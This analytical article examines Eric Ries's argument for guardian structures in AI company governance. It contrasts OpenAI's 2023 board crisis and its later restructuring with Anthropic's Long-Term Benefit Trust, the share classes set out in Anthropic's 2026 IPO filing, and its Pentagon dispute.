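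The best argument for a second tier is that the mission would still have had guardians after the board lost. The directors who fired Altman were OpenAI's only guardians, so when they gave in, they also had to bargain over their replacements. With trustees above them, Altman could have returned and the directors could have resigned, leaving the trustees to choose the next board. Employees might have demanded that the trustees resign too. Novo's foundation could probably survive that, because it owns more than a quarter of the company and holds most of the votes. A purpose trust, which Ries also recommends, owns no such stake and would have to rely on its legal rights, as OpenAI's board did.

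## What did he want AI companies to learn, and does their experience bear him out?

Ries thinks ordinary shareholder control, in which investors choose the directors, is unfit for companies that build advanced AI. He told Lenny's Newsletter that none of the AI companies present at a Vatican panel on AI governance had standard governance.

*Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*, Snappr News' report on a talk he gave in San Francisco in June 2026, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere and Palantir as companies with alternative oversight or unusual voting rights. But these arrangements are very different. Google and Meta gave their founders extra votes long before the current AI boom, and many technology companies with no special worries about safety do the same. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon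 Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders may want control because they fear what investors would do with AI, or simply for its own sake.

Ries wants AI companies to have, at minimum, a PBC charter, which takes a two-page filing in Delaware. He wants the charter to state a specific purpose. Answer.AI's charter commits the company to increasing society's understanding of the benefits and risks of AI through research, teaching and discussion, and to developing useful applications. Ries told Aakash that he and Howard made the wording exhaustive because they were "very worried it would be misinterpreted".

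His cautionary example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Its mission statement was about helping innovative companies, but its charter allowed any lawful activity. Ries says courts read such wording as an instruction to maximise shareholder value, and he links the wording to the bank's lobbying for permission to take the risks that ruined it. The clause alone doesn't explain the collapse, since most American companies have similar wording and don't collapse.

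A PBC charter also proves little on its own. As Ries describes it, the charter permits directors to put the public benefit ahead of shareholder value, so they can also choose not to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, so their legal form can't explain any difference between them.

At Answer.AI, Howard is supposed to use that permission. Ries says the company had to promise recruits that it would use the technology appropriately, and "trust Jeremy" was enough for most of them. Several said they would not have taken any other job. Ries sees relying on Howard as an interim step toward an independent guardian. A founder's control is only as good as the founder and ends when the founder leaves.

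Ries also wants the public to share in AI's profits, through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. AI companies would contribute in exchange for waivers they want from certain rules, such as limits on training with copyrighted work. He called for "shared governance" too, but did not explain how the public would exercise it.

### What Ries helped Anthropic build

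Anthropic is Ries's main contrast with OpenAI. When he met its founders, they were still working out their first funding round. They expected the company to be worth trillions of dollars if it succeeded, which would create a strong temptation to misuse the technology. Ries says they put the right to create a trust in writing from the start, defended the idea during two years of fundraising, and adopted the trust at around the Series C, their third major round. Investors therefore knew about the plan before they invested.

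Anthropic's own account supports the early date. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a structure the company had been developing "since the birth of Anthropic" because it did not consider PBC status enough. Ries was one of several people the founders consulted, according to The Business Engineer's *Eric Ries on AI, Governance & The Architecture of Trust*. Outside lawyers who helped design and draft the trust described their work in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) three weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so the design was not a response to the crisis.

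The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and who elect their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it choose some of the company's directors, and Ries told Aakash that its power grows as the company reaches milestones. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

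One reason for doubt appeared a month later, when Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's board seats, resigned. The seat was still empty in early October, according to the pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust directors and three whom the trust had not chosen: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. For more than four months, the trust had a right to the majority but wasn't using it, and Dario Amodei, who breaks ties as chief executive, would have decided any vote that split the two groups.

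Ries described the trustees to Aakash as AI safety experts, which doesn't fit the four in office in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Safety expertise may matter less for resisting investors than for judging whether a model is safe to release.

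### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company had set out its new voting arrangements on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public.

| Share class | Main holders | Voting power |
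|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | The remaining 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

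The founders' share is new, and it adds founder control alongside the independent guardian that Ries prefers. It protects Anthropic from outside shareholders, who can't outvote the founders however many shares they buy. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. Ries recommends roughly this use of founder control as a bridge to an independent guardian, though here it could last for decades. He is not known to have commented on the filing.

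Until then the trustees' direct powers are modest. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, give advice, and are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, so they can object through their directors.

Anthropic's trustees have a veto on safety in one situation. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether its risk assessments and its plans for a model are adequate, Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. But the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses unavoidable risks. There is no known case in which the trust has used this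 veto or otherwise overruled management. Trustees may have changed decisions in private, but outsiders can't know whether they did.

Who can overrule the trust also matters. In 2023, Anthropic's outside lawyers listed several ways to amend the trust, including a vote by a large majority of stockholders without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz read the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them.

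If he is right, an alliance of chief executive and employees, like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, has a legal way to win at Anthropic. That could prevent a repeat of November 2023, because the people with practical power would also have formal authority and nobody would need to threaten to resign. But the trust would then give little protection against founders who had strayed from the mission and kept their employees' loyalty, which is the kind of problem OpenAI's directors thought they had.

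Enforcement is another weak point by Ries's standards. Sharma found that outside investors can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce it, but none of them is the independent purpose protector Ries favours.

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that normally carry no votes, but they still have practical power over the company because they supply computing it needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The trust above Anthropic's board has not kept the company from making such large commitments.

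Those bills also make delaying a model expensive. Sharma recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, to see whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could probably get through 90 days. A longer pause would be harder, because customers might leave while the bills kept coming.

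### Did the structure make Anthropic braver?

Ries told Aakash that Anthropic seems "a little bit more courageous" than other AI companies. He credits this partly to Amodei's character and partly to the structure around him. He says most first-time founders "chicken out" when the stakes are high because nothing protects them.

The best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic risked a lot by holding out, but it is unclear what role, if any, the trust played in that decision.

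A former Anthropic employee, who posts as lebovic, raised the same doubt in Ries's Hacker News discussion in June 2026. Lebovic "wouldn't attribute much to the structure itself" and instead credited the early team, the close relationships among its researchers and their refusal to act against their values. Lebovic said parts of the company regularly went wrong as it grew and hired people from big technology firms, and that ordinary employees sometimes took concerns to Amodei, who then "shook things up". Lebovic trusted particular people at Anthropic but not the organisation.

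Ries called the comment "very astute" and answered with his comparison of a structure to a protective shell. But he also said that if you think Amodei could have shown such courage under a conventional structure, you are "kidding yourself". Lebovic said no example came to mind of something that would not have happened without the trust, and asked Ries to name one. Ries did not answer in the discussion's first five hours, although he replied to many other people.

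Another participant suggested the Pentagon dispute, since OpenAI and Google had not taken a similar stand. Lebovic thought Anthropic and OpenAI would probably each have made the same decisions under the other's structure. Lebovic conceded that an ordinary board outside the founders' control might have removed Anthropic's leaders if the dispute had destroyed the company's revenue. But the leaders of OpenAI and Google did not answer to an ordinary board either, and they chose differently.

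This is a serious problem for Ries, and his Vatican story makes it worse. If none of the leading AI companies has standard governance, then unusual governance can't explain why Anthropic behaved differently. He could reply that only Anthropic has separate trustees, but then he has a single example. There would be direct evidence for his claim if investors or directors had tried to force Amodei to back down and failed because of the trust, but no such attempt is known. Investors may have stayed quiet because they knew they would lose, but they may also have agreed with Amodei, or seen that the company would suffer without him. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) offers an explanation closer to lebovic's, that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to challenge the government.

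Lebovic also made the best argument for Ries's side, which is that the structure had attracted many people to Anthropic, including through a safety policy that lebovic understood only the trust could override. If those people made the difference and the trust helped recruit them, the trust did matter, though indirectly. Ries's experience with recruits at Answer.AI also supports this argument.

The trust may matter more when those people leave. A former Google employee wrote in the same discussion that early Google behaved well because people in power cared about doing the right thing, and that the company changed "one departure at a time". Ries agrees that most companies "fail the test of succession", and says only a structure can settle who chooses the successors. Anthropic hasn't faced this test, because all seven co-founders are still involved.

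Ries did not bring up OpenAI in the discussion. Lebovic and others did so only to compare it with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Ries has said very little about OpenAI's conversion to a PBC in October 2025. When Aakash asked what the change told him, he gave his one-board diagnosis and did not discuss the conversion. Aakash later asked whether Altman was a bad chief executive or trapped in a bad structure. Ries said that Altman had always been kind to him and had shown "high integrity", and that the focus on Altman "obscures the structural problems" that all AI companies need to fix. He wanted people to discuss "who should have insight, who should have control".

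The failed firing was one cause of the restructuring. Investors reportedly balked at leaving control with the nonprofit's board after November 2023, and OpenAI began planning to remove that control, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. OpenAI later revised the plan and defended the new version in a 13-page letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, who could still block it, as could Delaware's. The nonprofit kept formal control under the final arrangement.

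OpenAI now has two tiers, a nonprofit foundation and a PBC below it, but by Ries's test this is still close to one board, since seven of the foundation's eight directors also made up the company's whole board in May 2026. The eighth can object but can't outvote the other seven. The overlap also removes the main advantage a second tier might have had in 2023, because if employees forced out the company's board today, the foundation would probably lose nearly all its directors too.

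The attorneys general are closer to what Ries wants than OpenAI's second board is, because they have legal powers and don't need the company's money. Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring, warned in *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that the plan OpenAI announced in May 2025 would replace them as overseers with "shareholders who may or may not have any power". The attorneys general kept a role through the agreement they reached with OpenAI that October, but that role may not be permanent. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked them to change the agreement.

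The same article describes a Harvard law paper that compares the two companies. The paper concludes that Anthropic's arrangement is the better model, and the key difference it identifies is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. It does not credit Anthropic with resolving the tension between its mission and its investors. The paper predates the October filing and the founders' new share, but its conclusion still only partly supports Ries. He wants a guardian strong enough to refuse investors, while Anthropic, the company he holds up as a model, persuaded investors to accept a guardian they could remove.
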